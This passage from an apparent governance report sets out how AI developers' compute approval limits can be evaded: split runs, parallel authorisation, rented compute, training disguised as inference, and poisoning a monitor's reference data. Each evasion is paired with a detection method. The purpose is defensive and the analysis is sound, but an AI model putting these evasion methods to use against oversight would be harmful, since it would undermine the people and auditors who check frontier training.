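A more serious problem arises when many teams build on one base model. Suppose the base model took 800,000 GPU-hours to train and ten teams each spend 100,000 adapting it. The algorithm puts all of this work into one group of 1.8 million GPU-hours, although no single model has had more than 900,000. At a company where most research starts from the same few models, nearly every job could end up in one group.

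The company can avoid this by tracing back from each finished model and counting only the jobs that contributed to it. Each of the ten adapted models then comes to 900,000 GPU-hours. Tracing back from job 16 of the split run still finds all 16 jobs, which total 3.6 million GPU-hours.

If the base model is above the limit, even the smallest adaptation will be too. To prevent that, the company could restart the count at any checkpoint whose full training history the committee has approved. The company would still need the complete total for the European threshold.

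Parameter sweeps cause the opposite problem. In a sweep, a team trains many small models with different settings to see which works best. Twenty models at 60,000 GPU-hours each use 1.2 million in total, but if each starts from scratch, no checkpoint connects them and the program finds nothing. Usually the sweep is legitimate, because experiments are a large part of ordinary research, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. But a team could describe pieces of one run as a sweep. The auditor can check whether the jobs had different settings and whether the team discarded most of the resulting models.

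### Requests bunched just below the limit

Approval tickets can provide evidence even where checkpoint records are missing. If people shrink or divide their requests to avoid the committee, unusually many requests will fall just below the limit. Economists call this bunching and have studied it extensively in government purchasing, where contracts above a certain value need more open competition. Auditors there have long looked for split purchases, in which an official divides one large order into several small ones.

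To measure bunching, one sorts the requests into bands by size and compares the number in each band with the number one would expect if the limit had no effect:

B = Σ (n_j − c_j), summed over the bands just below the limit,

where n_j is the observed count in band j and c_j the expected count. The expected counts come from a smooth curve fitted to the bands further away.

*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) applied this formula to about half a million Colombian purchases. It found 49,631 more purchases than expected just below the threshold for small purchases. This excess was 86 per cent of all purchases in the last 5 per cent below the threshold. About a quarter of the excess was exactly at the threshold, which the law allows.

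People also like round numbers, so requests could cluster at a limit of exactly 1 million even if nobody was trying to avoid it. Colombia's thresholds depend on each agency's budget and change every January with the minimum wage, which let Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño distinguish avoidance from a preference for round numbers. The excess of contracts near the threshold moved when the threshold did, and it disappeared when they tested the previous year's value. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure at any value, showed no excess at the higher threshold for open tenders.

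A company that changes its limit can run a similar check. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts bunched just below new thresholds introduced by a Czech reform. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners.

Suppose the invented developer counts a year's requests in bands of 100,000 GPU-hours. The three bands from 600,000 to 900,000 contain 21, 18 and 15 requests. If the trend continued, the band from 900,000 to the limit of 1 million would contain about 12, but it contains 31. The excess is B = 31 − 12 = 19. If requests arrive independently and 12 is the true average, a count of 31 or more would occur by chance about three times in a million. Teams copy each other's forms and plan around the same deadlines, so a count this high is more likely than that calculation suggests,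 but 19 extra requests would still justify a closer look.

The test detects run-splitting that is common across the company and would probably miss the invented team. Its four requests of 900,000 would raise the count in an otherwise normal year from 12 to 16, and a count of 16 or more occurs by chance in about one year in six. Even when the excess is large, the test doesn't show which 19 of the 31 requests are the extra ones.

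It also can't show whether anyone split a purchase. For each small purchase, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for "siblings", meaning other purchases of the same type of product by the same agency within 45 days. Purchases just below the threshold were no more likely than others to have a sibling. They were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one that went to the same supplier, on a base of 2 per cent. By this measure, splitting explained little of the excess. Officials may have trimmed their estimates, or chosen the small-purchase procedure over another because it was cheap.

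A check for split training runs could look for requests from one team within 45 days that share a base model or dataset. Adding the requests together would not be enough to show that a run was split, because any two requests for 900,000 GPU-hours would exceed a threshold of 1 million, even if they were for unrelated runs.

Colombian contracts also often grew after the award. Of the contracts bunched just below the threshold for open tenders, 46.2 per cent ended up above it. At an AI developer, a run might likewise be approved at 900,000 GPU-hours and later extended to 1.3 million. An auditor who looks only at the original approvals would miss the extension.

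*Recurrent losers* (2026) studies Philippine contracts with budgets near the ceilings that determine how senior the approving official must be. These ceilings are closer to a company's internal limits. The paper looks for markets where the same firms keep losing to the same winners, a possible sign of sham bids. Where these patterns were most interconnected, 20 per cent of contracts had budgets within 5 per cent below a ceiling, against 10 per cent in the comparison group. But some clusters of budgets did not match any ceiling.

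Bunching can also have good results. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that Italian officials who kept public works below a threshold attracted fewer bidders. The effects on price were mixed, but the effects on other outcomes were positive. A research manager who cuts an experiment to 950,000 GPU-hours to avoid a three-week wait may also be saving the company money.

### What counts towards a run

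Whether a group of jobs exceeds the limit depends on which compute the company counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a project uses, except compute used only to reduce risks to society and compute that went into existing open resources. Under that rule, the sweep of 20 small models counts as 1.2 million GPU-hours and needs the committee's approval. The default rule proposed by Erben and colleagues would count only the winning model's 60,000 GPU-hours, because the other 19 models add nothing to its parameters.

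Casper and colleagues criticise narrower rules from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include large AI developers. They say the Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute would leave out repeated computation and discarded branches. A discarded branch is a stretch of training that a team abandons, for example because the model got worse and the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint. There is a case for leaving out discarded branches because they add nothing to the finished model, but the team decides which branches to discard and can do so after seeing the compute total.

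The exclusions that Casper and colleagues allow need careful wording too. If a developer could publish a half-trained model and then subtract its compute as an open resource, it could reset the count whenever it liked. A company could close this gap by excluding compute only for models that others had trained.

Fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model, can also split compute across runs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer who starts with a model trained using less compute than a legal threshold and fine-tunes it with an amount that is also below the threshold, though the total may exceed it. Counting all fine-tuning would close the loophole but overwhelm regulators with small cases, since fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. Hugging Face alone listed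 more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. They estimate from published scaling data that about 14.4 per cent more compute improves a model's test loss (its prediction error on new text) by 2 per cent, the smallest improvement they could confidently distinguish from noise. The 15 per cent threshold applies to all the fine-tuning combined, so dividing the work into smaller jobs doesn't avoid it.

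Suppose the invented team starts from a flagship model that took 20 million GPU-hours to train. Each of its four requests is 4.5 per cent of that, but together they are 18 per cent, so they count. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that, under the European Commission's guidelines, an organisation that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. If a company borrowed that higher threshold for its internal rule, the team could use up to 6.7 million GPU-hours without counting any of them.

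Distillation, which means training a new model on an older model's outputs, can avoid both the limit and the lineage check. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of up to about ten. They describe how a developer could train a large "incognito" model, never release it, and sell a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model may be trained only on generated text, so no checkpoint connects it to the larger one. EU guidelines count the original model's compute for distilled versions, according to Technology's Legal Edge. To apply the same rule, a company would have to record which model generated each dataset.

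Casper and colleagues also recommend itemised reports. If the invented team had to list its starting checkpoint, crashed attempts, abandoned branches, sweeps and generated data separately, an auditor could recalculate the total under any of these rules. The team could then hide the split only by omitting an item or falsifying one, and the auditor could check the report against the storage logs.

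## Compute used outside the main approval channel

Lineage checks find a split run only if its jobs are on clusters whose records the auditor receives. A team can avoid both the checks and the safety committee through parallel authorisation, which means getting approval from someone with a separate budget or separate chips.

Suppose the invented developer's product group holds 5,000 of the company's 100,000 chips in reserve for new releases. It manages them with its own Kubernetes system, so jobs on those chips never appear in Slurm. If the head of the product group lends the reserve to the research team for 30 days, the team gets its 3.6 million GPU-hours. A real manager has agreed to the loan, but the committee has never seen a request.

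There are other ways to do the same thing, and they leave evidence in different places.

| Who approves | Where the run appears | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A second budget holder, on the main cluster | Slurm, under a project the committee doesn't review | Comparing every large job with the committee's approvals |
| A product team, from its reserve | The product group's own logs | Counting the reserve's chips and asking for its logs |
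| A manager with a separate cloud account | The cloud provider's records and invoice | Collecting invoices from every department |
| A partner, on its own cluster | The partner's records | The contract, or a checkpoint that arrives from outside |

Many companies already have trouble seeing all their compute in one place. Their GPUs may be on their own premises, in public clouds or with specialist rental firms, and the telemetry can differ between these locations, according to TechRadar's *Uncovering the operational blind spots driving GPU overspend*. Teams often monitor them with separate tools, which makes it harder to connect a cost with the job responsible. The article is about companies in general rather than AI developers specifically. Its writer is an executive at Datadog, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in stressing the problem.

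### When a second channel is legitimate

A company may have good reasons for a second approval channel. A product team has to add chips quickly when customer demand jumps, and a committee set up to review research would slow it down. A partner that contributes chips to a joint project will want its own managers to decide how to use them. Work for a government customer may be secret from most employees, including most of the committee.

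The approval is falsified when someone misstates it. For example, the research team might tell the head of product that the committee had already agreed, or the head of product might claim authority over training runs that the job doesn't include. An auditor would look for a written rule that lets the second approver authorise training, and would check that the GPU-hours are still counted in the committee's totals. For a secret project, one committee member with clearance could review the run and enter only its size in the shared record.

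The two channels also need a common limit on the total compute for a single run. If a research manager and the head of product can each approve up to 1 million GPU-hours alone, a team can get 900,000 from each for the same run, and neither will have exceeded their authority.

### Compute accounting

An auditor who starts from approvals can't find a channel that nobody has mentioned. Compute accounting starts from the chips instead. Every hour of every chip the company has must belong somewhere:

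capacity = approved use + recorded but unapproved use + idle and broken chips + unexplained remainder.

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The company's records supply the next three quantities, and the remainder is whatever is left over. If a job is in the scheduler but has no approval, it counts as recorded but unapproved use. If it never reached the scheduler, its hours are in the remainder. (This is a different exercise from the one in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which concerns the compute that counts towards a single model.)

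The idea of accounting for a data centre's chip-hours comes from research on arms-control-style agreements between countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a registry of what its chips do and lets inspectors check it. The inspectors might re-run part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether it gives the declared result. The operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this last step "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying what chips are doing, and credit then-forthcoming work by Baker and colleagues with progress on it.

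Baker and colleagues (2025) distinguish between checking that declared workloads are what the operator claims and checking that no undeclared workloads ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on this distinction. Its method is meant to give a verifier raw evidence of compute use that the cluster's operator can't tamper with. The paper does not address which workloads should be allowed, so a company would still have to compare the evidence with its approvals.

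A third proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor would sign statements about what the chip has done, and software would combine the statements from many chips into a single claim, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key. This would prevent an administrator from secretly shortening a job record. But the design still needs years of engineering, and early versions may have to compromise on security. It would also provide no information about runs on chips that lack the enclosure.

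These proposals assume that the cheat is a government with ample resources. An auditor invited by a company can count the machines, read the code and interview staff, and Scher and Thiergart think that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount of compute and its allocation as verifiable now or soon. The amount is easier to verify, because an inspector can count chips but has to interpret records to learn what the chips did.

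### The invented developer's accounts

After the team's month on the product group's reserve, an auditor draws up the accounts for the whole company.

| Item | Source | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Purchase records: 100,000 chips for 30 days | 72.0 |
| Recorded jobs with an approval | Slurm and approval tickets | 61.2 |
| Recorded jobs without one | Slurm | 1.2 |
| Idle or under repair | Telemetry and repair tickets | 6.0 |
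| Unexplained remainder | 72.0 − 62.4 − 6.0 | 3.6 |

The remainder equals what 5,000 chips can supply in 30 days, which might lead the auditor to examine the reserve. This match doesn't prove that anyone trained a model there. The product group could have spent the month serving customers, as intended, and never sent its logs to the auditor. The group's own records, or telemetry from its machines, should show how the chips were used.

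The auditor may not notice the remainder if the error in the other figures is too large. If the error is at most 2 per cent of capacity, or 1.44 million GPU-hours, the true remainder is between 2.16 and 5.04 million, so a substantial amount of compute is certainly missing. If the error could be as large as 6 per cent, or 4.32 million, the true remainder could be anything from zero to 7.92 million, and measurement error could account for all of it.

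An error of 2 per cent is easy to reach. Suppose 500 new chips were in the purchase records for the month but still in their boxes (0.36 million GPU-hours), some job records were lost (0.48 million), and the estimate of idle time was wrong by a tenth (0.60 million). These add up to 1.44 million. If the errors were independent and honest, they would partly cancel, and the usual formula for combining them gives about 0.85 million:

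√(0.36² + 0.48² + 0.60²) ≈ 0.85.

But someone who is hiding a run can push every figure in the same direction, so the auditor should use the sum.

Showing that no unapproved run took place requires more precision than detecting this one. An auditor can rule out a run above the committee's limit of 1 million GPU-hours only if the remainder plus its error is less than 1 million, or 1.4 per cent of capacity. An auditor with a 2 per cent error can find the team's run but miss one of 1.2 million GPU-hours. Small remainders also matter if they recur. At 0.9 million GPU-hours a month, a team could accumulate 7.2 million in eight months, enough to pass the European threshold at the assumed 40 per cent utilisation.

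The team could also eliminate the remainder by listing the 5,000 chips as under repair, which would raise the idle figure from 6.0 to 9.6 million GPU-hours and balance the accounts. An auditor should therefore check idle chips as carefully as busy ones, for example by looking for the replacement parts that so many repairs would have required. Telemetry may not settle the question. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that on-device counters can be "reset, forged, or suppressed by a privileged host", and even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. Readings from a sensor outside the chip are harder to falsify. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests declared work against the electric current a GPU draws, though this check can fail without warning if someone has corrupted the reference recording.

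### Publishing and auditing the totals

Dean and Larsen's log is the first step towards published accounts of this kind. In the second step, the company adds up the GPU-hours and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the work into "capabilities" and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that helps make AI systems more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The company then estimates idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, capabilities research and development accounts for 64 per cent of the compute, serving customers for 19 per cent and idle chips for 7 per cent.

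In the third step, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an explanation of its method, an estimate of its error rate and a list of any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The sample comes from the log, so it can't include the team's run if the product group never logged it. In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

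Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that California law requires and later move to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability.

They still expect cheating, and their diagram of the process marks seven kinds of attack, five of them between the chips and the database. They are particularly concerned about the other two, using external compute and misclassifying capabilities work, because a company can start doing either without intending to deceive. For example, a manager with a target to meet may send work to an outside firm simply because the compute used there won't be counted.

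Dean and Larsen also warn of deception by executives and of "internal conspiracies the leadership doesn't know about". Parallel authorisation could involve either. If the head of product had quietly lent out the reserve, the chief executive could sign a false disclosure in good faith. Dean and Larsen hope that the risk of signing a false disclosure would make chief executives and boards check more carefully. They also recommend that each report state that the company is not using external compute or misclassifying work. To state this honestly, the company would have to ask every department whether it rents chips.

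According to Dean and Larsen, the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. With additional auditing measures, they argue, error could be limited to about 6 per cent even then. Their summary of this argument doesn't specify what the 6 per cent is a share of, and the invented run shows how much that matters:

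- If it is a share of all the company's compute, it amounts to 4.32 million GPU-hours, more than the run used.
- If it is a share of capabilities compute, and the invented developer divides its chips as in the sample disclosure, it is about 2.8 million, and the run would stand out.
- If it is the share of compute that ends up in the wrong category, it measures a different problem. A run that someone recorded as customer service would be in the wrong category, but no GPU-hours would be missing.

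The 6 per cent error in the invented accounts therefore does not test Dean and Larsen's claim. The claim is also a prediction about a proposed scheme, not an audit finding. They write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

### Converting between kinds of chip

Real developers own several kinds of chips, unlike the hypothetical developer, which owns only one. Dean and Larsen propose counting them all in a common unit, such as "H100-equivalents", and requiring companies to publish the conversion ratios.

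No single ratio is right for every job. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the two are about equal for a training run limited by arithmetic. But the H200 moves data to and from its memory about 1.4 times as fast, and the speed of text generation often depends on that. How a company counts its hardware also matters. Nvidia's GB200 combines two GPUs and a conventional processor, so an inventory that lists each GB200 as one GPU will include only half of those GPUs.

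Suppose the invented developer replaces 40,000 of its H100s with 16,000 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100s. Its capacity is still 72 million H100-hours. If the finance department uses 2.5 but the engineers who add up the jobs use 2.2, and the new chips are busy all month, the two totals will differ by

16,000 × 720 × (2.5 − 2.2) ≈ 3.5 million H100-hours.

This is almost as much as the team's run. An honest disagreement over the ratio could produce a remainder that looks like a hidden run, and someone could deliberately choose a ratio that conceals a real one.

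The auditor can avoid most of this error by reconciling each kind of chip separately, in chip-hours, and converting only the remainders to H100-hours. If 2,000 of the new chips are missing from the records for a month, the remainder is 1.44 million chip-hours regardless of the conversion ratio. The ratio affects only the comparison with the committee's limit, where those chip-hours count as 3.6 million H100-hours at a ratio of 2.5, or 3.2 million at 2.2.

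The approval form also has to specify the type of chip. An approval for 900,000 GPU-hours is just under the limit if the chips are H100s. On the newer chips, the same approval allows work equivalent to 2.25 million H100-hours, and a team could use all of it without breaking any term of the approval.

### Totals that the requesting team cannot edit

The accounts are only as reliable as the capacity figure, which should come from records outside the requesting team's control. A chip purchase produces an order, a delivery note and a payment record, and the supplier keeps its own copies. An auditor can compare the serial numbers on the delivery notes with those on the machines in the building. A research team with full control of the scheduler could delete a job's record but not Nvidia's record of a 5,000-chip sale.

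Contracts for fixed capacity are also useful here. Their invoices contain little information about use, but they show how many chips the company was entitled to, and the company's records must account for what every chip did.

Electricity bills set a rough upper bound on compute use. The invented developer's declared chips can draw at most 70 megawatts. If the meter regularly shows more than that, after an allowance for cooling and other equipment, the building probably contains undeclared chips. But an extra 5,000 chips could easily go unnoticed, because a cluster rarely runs at full power.

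In November 2026, companies doing at least $1 billion of business in California had to publicly report their greenhouse-gas emissions, including those from the power they use. The rule covers the large AI companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published such a report before, according to Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026). Companies can work out the figures partly from their energy bills. Existing corporate carbon reports don't separate AI from other computing, according to Marketplace. An annual total for a whole company won't reveal one training run, but it could expose a large error in the declared number of chips.

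### Rented and partner compute

All these checks fail if the capacity figure never included the chips. Suppose the head of product rents 5,000 chips from a cloud provider instead of lending the reserve. The company's own 72 million GPU-hours can then balance with no remainder, while the team trains on another 3.6 million that nobody added to the total.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides verification into two tasks for this reason. The auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and they have to confirm that there is no compute they can't see. Lifland lists approval before training runs among the rules that depend on both. (The post appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which also carried Dean and Larsen's proposal, so the two are not independent endorsements of the idea.)

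An auditor can look for rented chips by asking the finance department for every payment to a cloud provider by any department or subsidiary, and comparing the accounts with those the committee knows about. The auditor can also ask each provider for a list of all accounts in the company's name. Seferis and Fist's scheme for detecting split runs also requires the provider to know which accounts belong to a customer, so that it can add up that customer's workloads.

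Payment records may not show that a company used a partner's cluster. The partner might supply computing time without an invoice, in exchange for early access to a model or as part of an investment. The auditor then has to read the contracts and ask the partner how many GPU-hours the company's staff used.

Governments have a similar problem with chips whose owner and user are different. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute comes from chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. Under the rule, a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers may be in violation. An auditor could similarly report a partner's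 refusal to confirm usage as unresolved rather than as zero usage.

A team that trains a model on outside compute has to copy it back to use it at the company. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The company's storage logs would record a file of that size arriving from outside, and no job on any known cluster could have produced it. The file could also be a public model that an engineer downloaded, which the auditor can check by comparing it with the public copy.

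Data is harder to trace than a checkpoint. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how an outside company could generate training data with an AI model, filter or grade it, and send the developer only the results. The compute would be on the outside company's accounts, and no checkpoint would pass between the two companies. AI Futures Project suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and that auditors with access similar to that of privileged employees check that they comply. Without such a ban, the auditor would have to ask the supplier of each large dataset how much compute was used to make it.

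## Training recorded as other kinds of work

A company's compute accounts can balance even when someone has recorded a training run as a different kind of work. Suppose the invented developer's head of product has a genuine approval to use the reserve of 5,000 chips for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The research team instead trains a model on the chips for the whole month, and the product group sends the auditor complete logs. The accounts show the correct total of 3.6 million GPU-hours but list them as approved inference.

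A team could also label a run as evaluation or safety work. These labels are harder to check because both kinds of work can legitimately include training. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to see what a malicious user could make it do, and safety researchers train models to monitor other models. A label can also be accurate when a run begins and become false later. For example, an evaluation team might fine-tune a model for a test, find that it has improved more than expected, and keep training it under the same approval.

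### How training differs from inference on the hardware

During inference, a model runs only a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, as Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

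A busy inference job can use a chip as heavily as training does. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. About 35 per cent fell within the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

In a large training run, each chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before starting the next step. Power use falls during the exchange and rises again afterwards, in a regular cycle. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster can lose 80 to 95 per cent of its load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes such swings at a Meta data centre with 83,000 GPUs and warns that they can threaten the electricity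 grid's stability. Inference usually has no shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Training is also recognisable on a single chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports measurements from a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The optimiser update was the most distinctive part of the signal, because the chip briefly draws less power during this step, which depends mainly on memory speed.

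### Detecting training from chip readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings that Nvidia chips already provide are enough to identify training. They collected nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic, and did not look at the code, the data or the model. Their 1,404 runs on nine GPU models took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training as something else.

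The classifier was a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on each 30-second window of readings. In runs not used to train it, it classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of the windows recorded during model training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used that disguise. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of the training data. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest families, which they had designed after studying how the classifier worked.

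Those results matter less for a large run, because the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that used several chips at once. But these tests used at most eight chips in one server, so it is unclear how well the classifier would work on a run that uses 5,000 chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp had similar results with their probe. They recorded 930 five-second traces of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing, and their classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models left out of its training data. They also tested it on four disguises, each time after extra training on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule for detecting the optimiser update raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

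The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so the invented team's 30-day run would take about 42 to 98 days.

### Detecting training from a building's power

An auditor can also meter the building's electricity supply, where tampering with the chips' software cannot change the readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their simulations, one large job uses 90 per cent of the AI computing power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has to classify the large job as training or inference from a five-minute power trace.

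It divides the trace into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for a strong rhythm that changes gradually, because heat, faults and slow machines can make a real run speed up or slow down. Each possible sequence of frequencies gets a score:

V = (1/N) × (Σ L_j − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|).

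N is the number of frames, L_j is the strength of the swing at the chosen frequency in frame j (on a logarithmic scale, relative to the frame's median), and k_j is the index of that frequency, counting up from the lowest. The penalty λ, set to 1, discourages jumps between frequencies. The detector reports training if the best score is above a threshold that only 1 per cent of the inference traces exceed.

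When the operator hid nothing, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of training runs, even when the runs' rhythm drifted widely. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of concealing a run, in 46 settings. The detector still caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows in 43 of them. The strongest concealment hid up to 73 per cent of windows, so an inspector who took a single five-minute reading would probably miss the run.

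Metering for longer helps detection, but testing each of a day's 288 windows separately at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the windows into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent for the whole day. The test caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the strongest concealment, and would have missed nearly all the rest no matter how long the meter ran.

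In small experiments, the methods that worked best against the detector needed between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to train a model to the same quality. At the lower figure, the invented team would need about 6.9 million GPU-hours instead of 3.6 million, and would have to hide the extra hours too. But the experiments trained a model with only 30 million parameters on one chip, so the extra compute needed at frontier scale could be quite different.

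The detection rates are also uncertain because they come from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half on a model that Ko and Zhu developed in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) to study effects on the grid. They built the inference half themselves from published descriptions of how companies serve models, and have not checked it against measurements.

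The existing meters in a real building may be too slow. The detector needs at least two readings a second, and with one a second it caught only 33 per cent of undisguised runs. According to Ardestani and colleagues, Meta's monitoring system reads its most critical equipment as often as every three seconds. The rhythm may also be too slow for the detector. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range from one swing per second to one every tens of seconds, but the detector's lowest frequency is about one every three seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

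Companies may also smooth out the power swings from training for innocent reasons. Meta has software that does this to protect the grid, and it reduces performance by less than 3 per cent. In a test on a region-scale cluster, it eliminated them completely. A steady power reading is therefore weak evidence that a building is only doing inference. Engineers switch the software on with a single setting, so an auditor could look for that setting in stored job scripts and ask why a job recorded as inference needed it.

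Evaluation can also produce false alarms, because a large batch of tests may repeat the same operations simultaneously across many chips. If a company runs any approved large-scale training in the building, the detector will find a rhythm but won't identify which job produced it. An internal auditor would learn more from a meter on a hall or row of machines that the company uses only for inference, such as the product group's reserve.

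### Comparing a job with its declared use

Classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar inference workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own recordings from an H200. One labelled all the ordinary processing of users' prompts as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

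Kimpson instead proposes recording examples of permitted work and flagging anything that looks different, so the monitor doesn't need to learn what training looks like. This method suits false labels because it directly checks whether a job resembles the work described in its approval.

He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, using a model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows that contained training, whether or not the training was disguised. When he hid 188 short episodes of training among periods of inference, it detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour, so the true false-alarm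 rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour.

A small amount of training in the monitor's reference recordings can disable it. The monitor scores each window by how much it differs from permitted work, and flags the window if the score is above a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of 340 reference windows scored above it. He then added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds' worth. These had high scores and made up 5.03 per cent of the enlarged set of 358, so the threshold rose to the level of their scores. Detection of one hidden run fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong.

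Testing the monitor with a known training run might not reveal the problem. The monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, because that training was easier to tell apart from permitted work than the hidden run was. Kimpson recommends testing with runs that closely resemble permitted work. He also says the verifier should witness the reference recordings to make sure nobody trains during them.

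An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, Kimpson included idle time when setting the threshold but left it out of the examples of normal activity the monitor had learned from. The monitor therefore treated idle time as unusual, which raised the threshold, and it missed all 188 episodes. This time, testing the monitor on a known training run would have exposed the error, because the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of undisguised training.

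A company could easily contaminate its reference by building it from past jobs labelled as inference. If one of those jobs was really training, the monitor would treat training as normal. The company would also need recordings of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference, the monitor flagged all of it. A monitor that used recordings from a single session flagged 29 per cent of text generation from other days, so the recordings should cover several days. An AI developer that regularly introduces new models would have to keep updating the reference, and training could get into it with each update.

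An alarm from this kind of monitor means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI computing set off the alarm almost continuously, and so did a run that discarded every change to the model.

### How many flags would be false

Most flags could be false even with an accurate classifier, because mislabelled training is probably rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 jobs labelled as inference, and one is actually training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would almost certainly flag the training job. It would also flag about 31 of the other 999 jobs (999 × 0.0306), so only about one flag in 32 would be correct.

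In general, the share of flags that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of jobs that are mislabelled training, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. With s = 98.9 per cent and f = 3.06 per cent, the results for 1,000 jobs are:

| Mislabelled jobs | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
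| 1 | 1.0 | 30.6 | 3% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| 50 | 49.5 | 29.1 | 63% |

The disguise that is hardest to detect is caught 43 per cent of the time. If the single training job used it, the auditor would still have about 31 false flags to investigate, and the job would more likely than not be missing from the list of flagged jobs.

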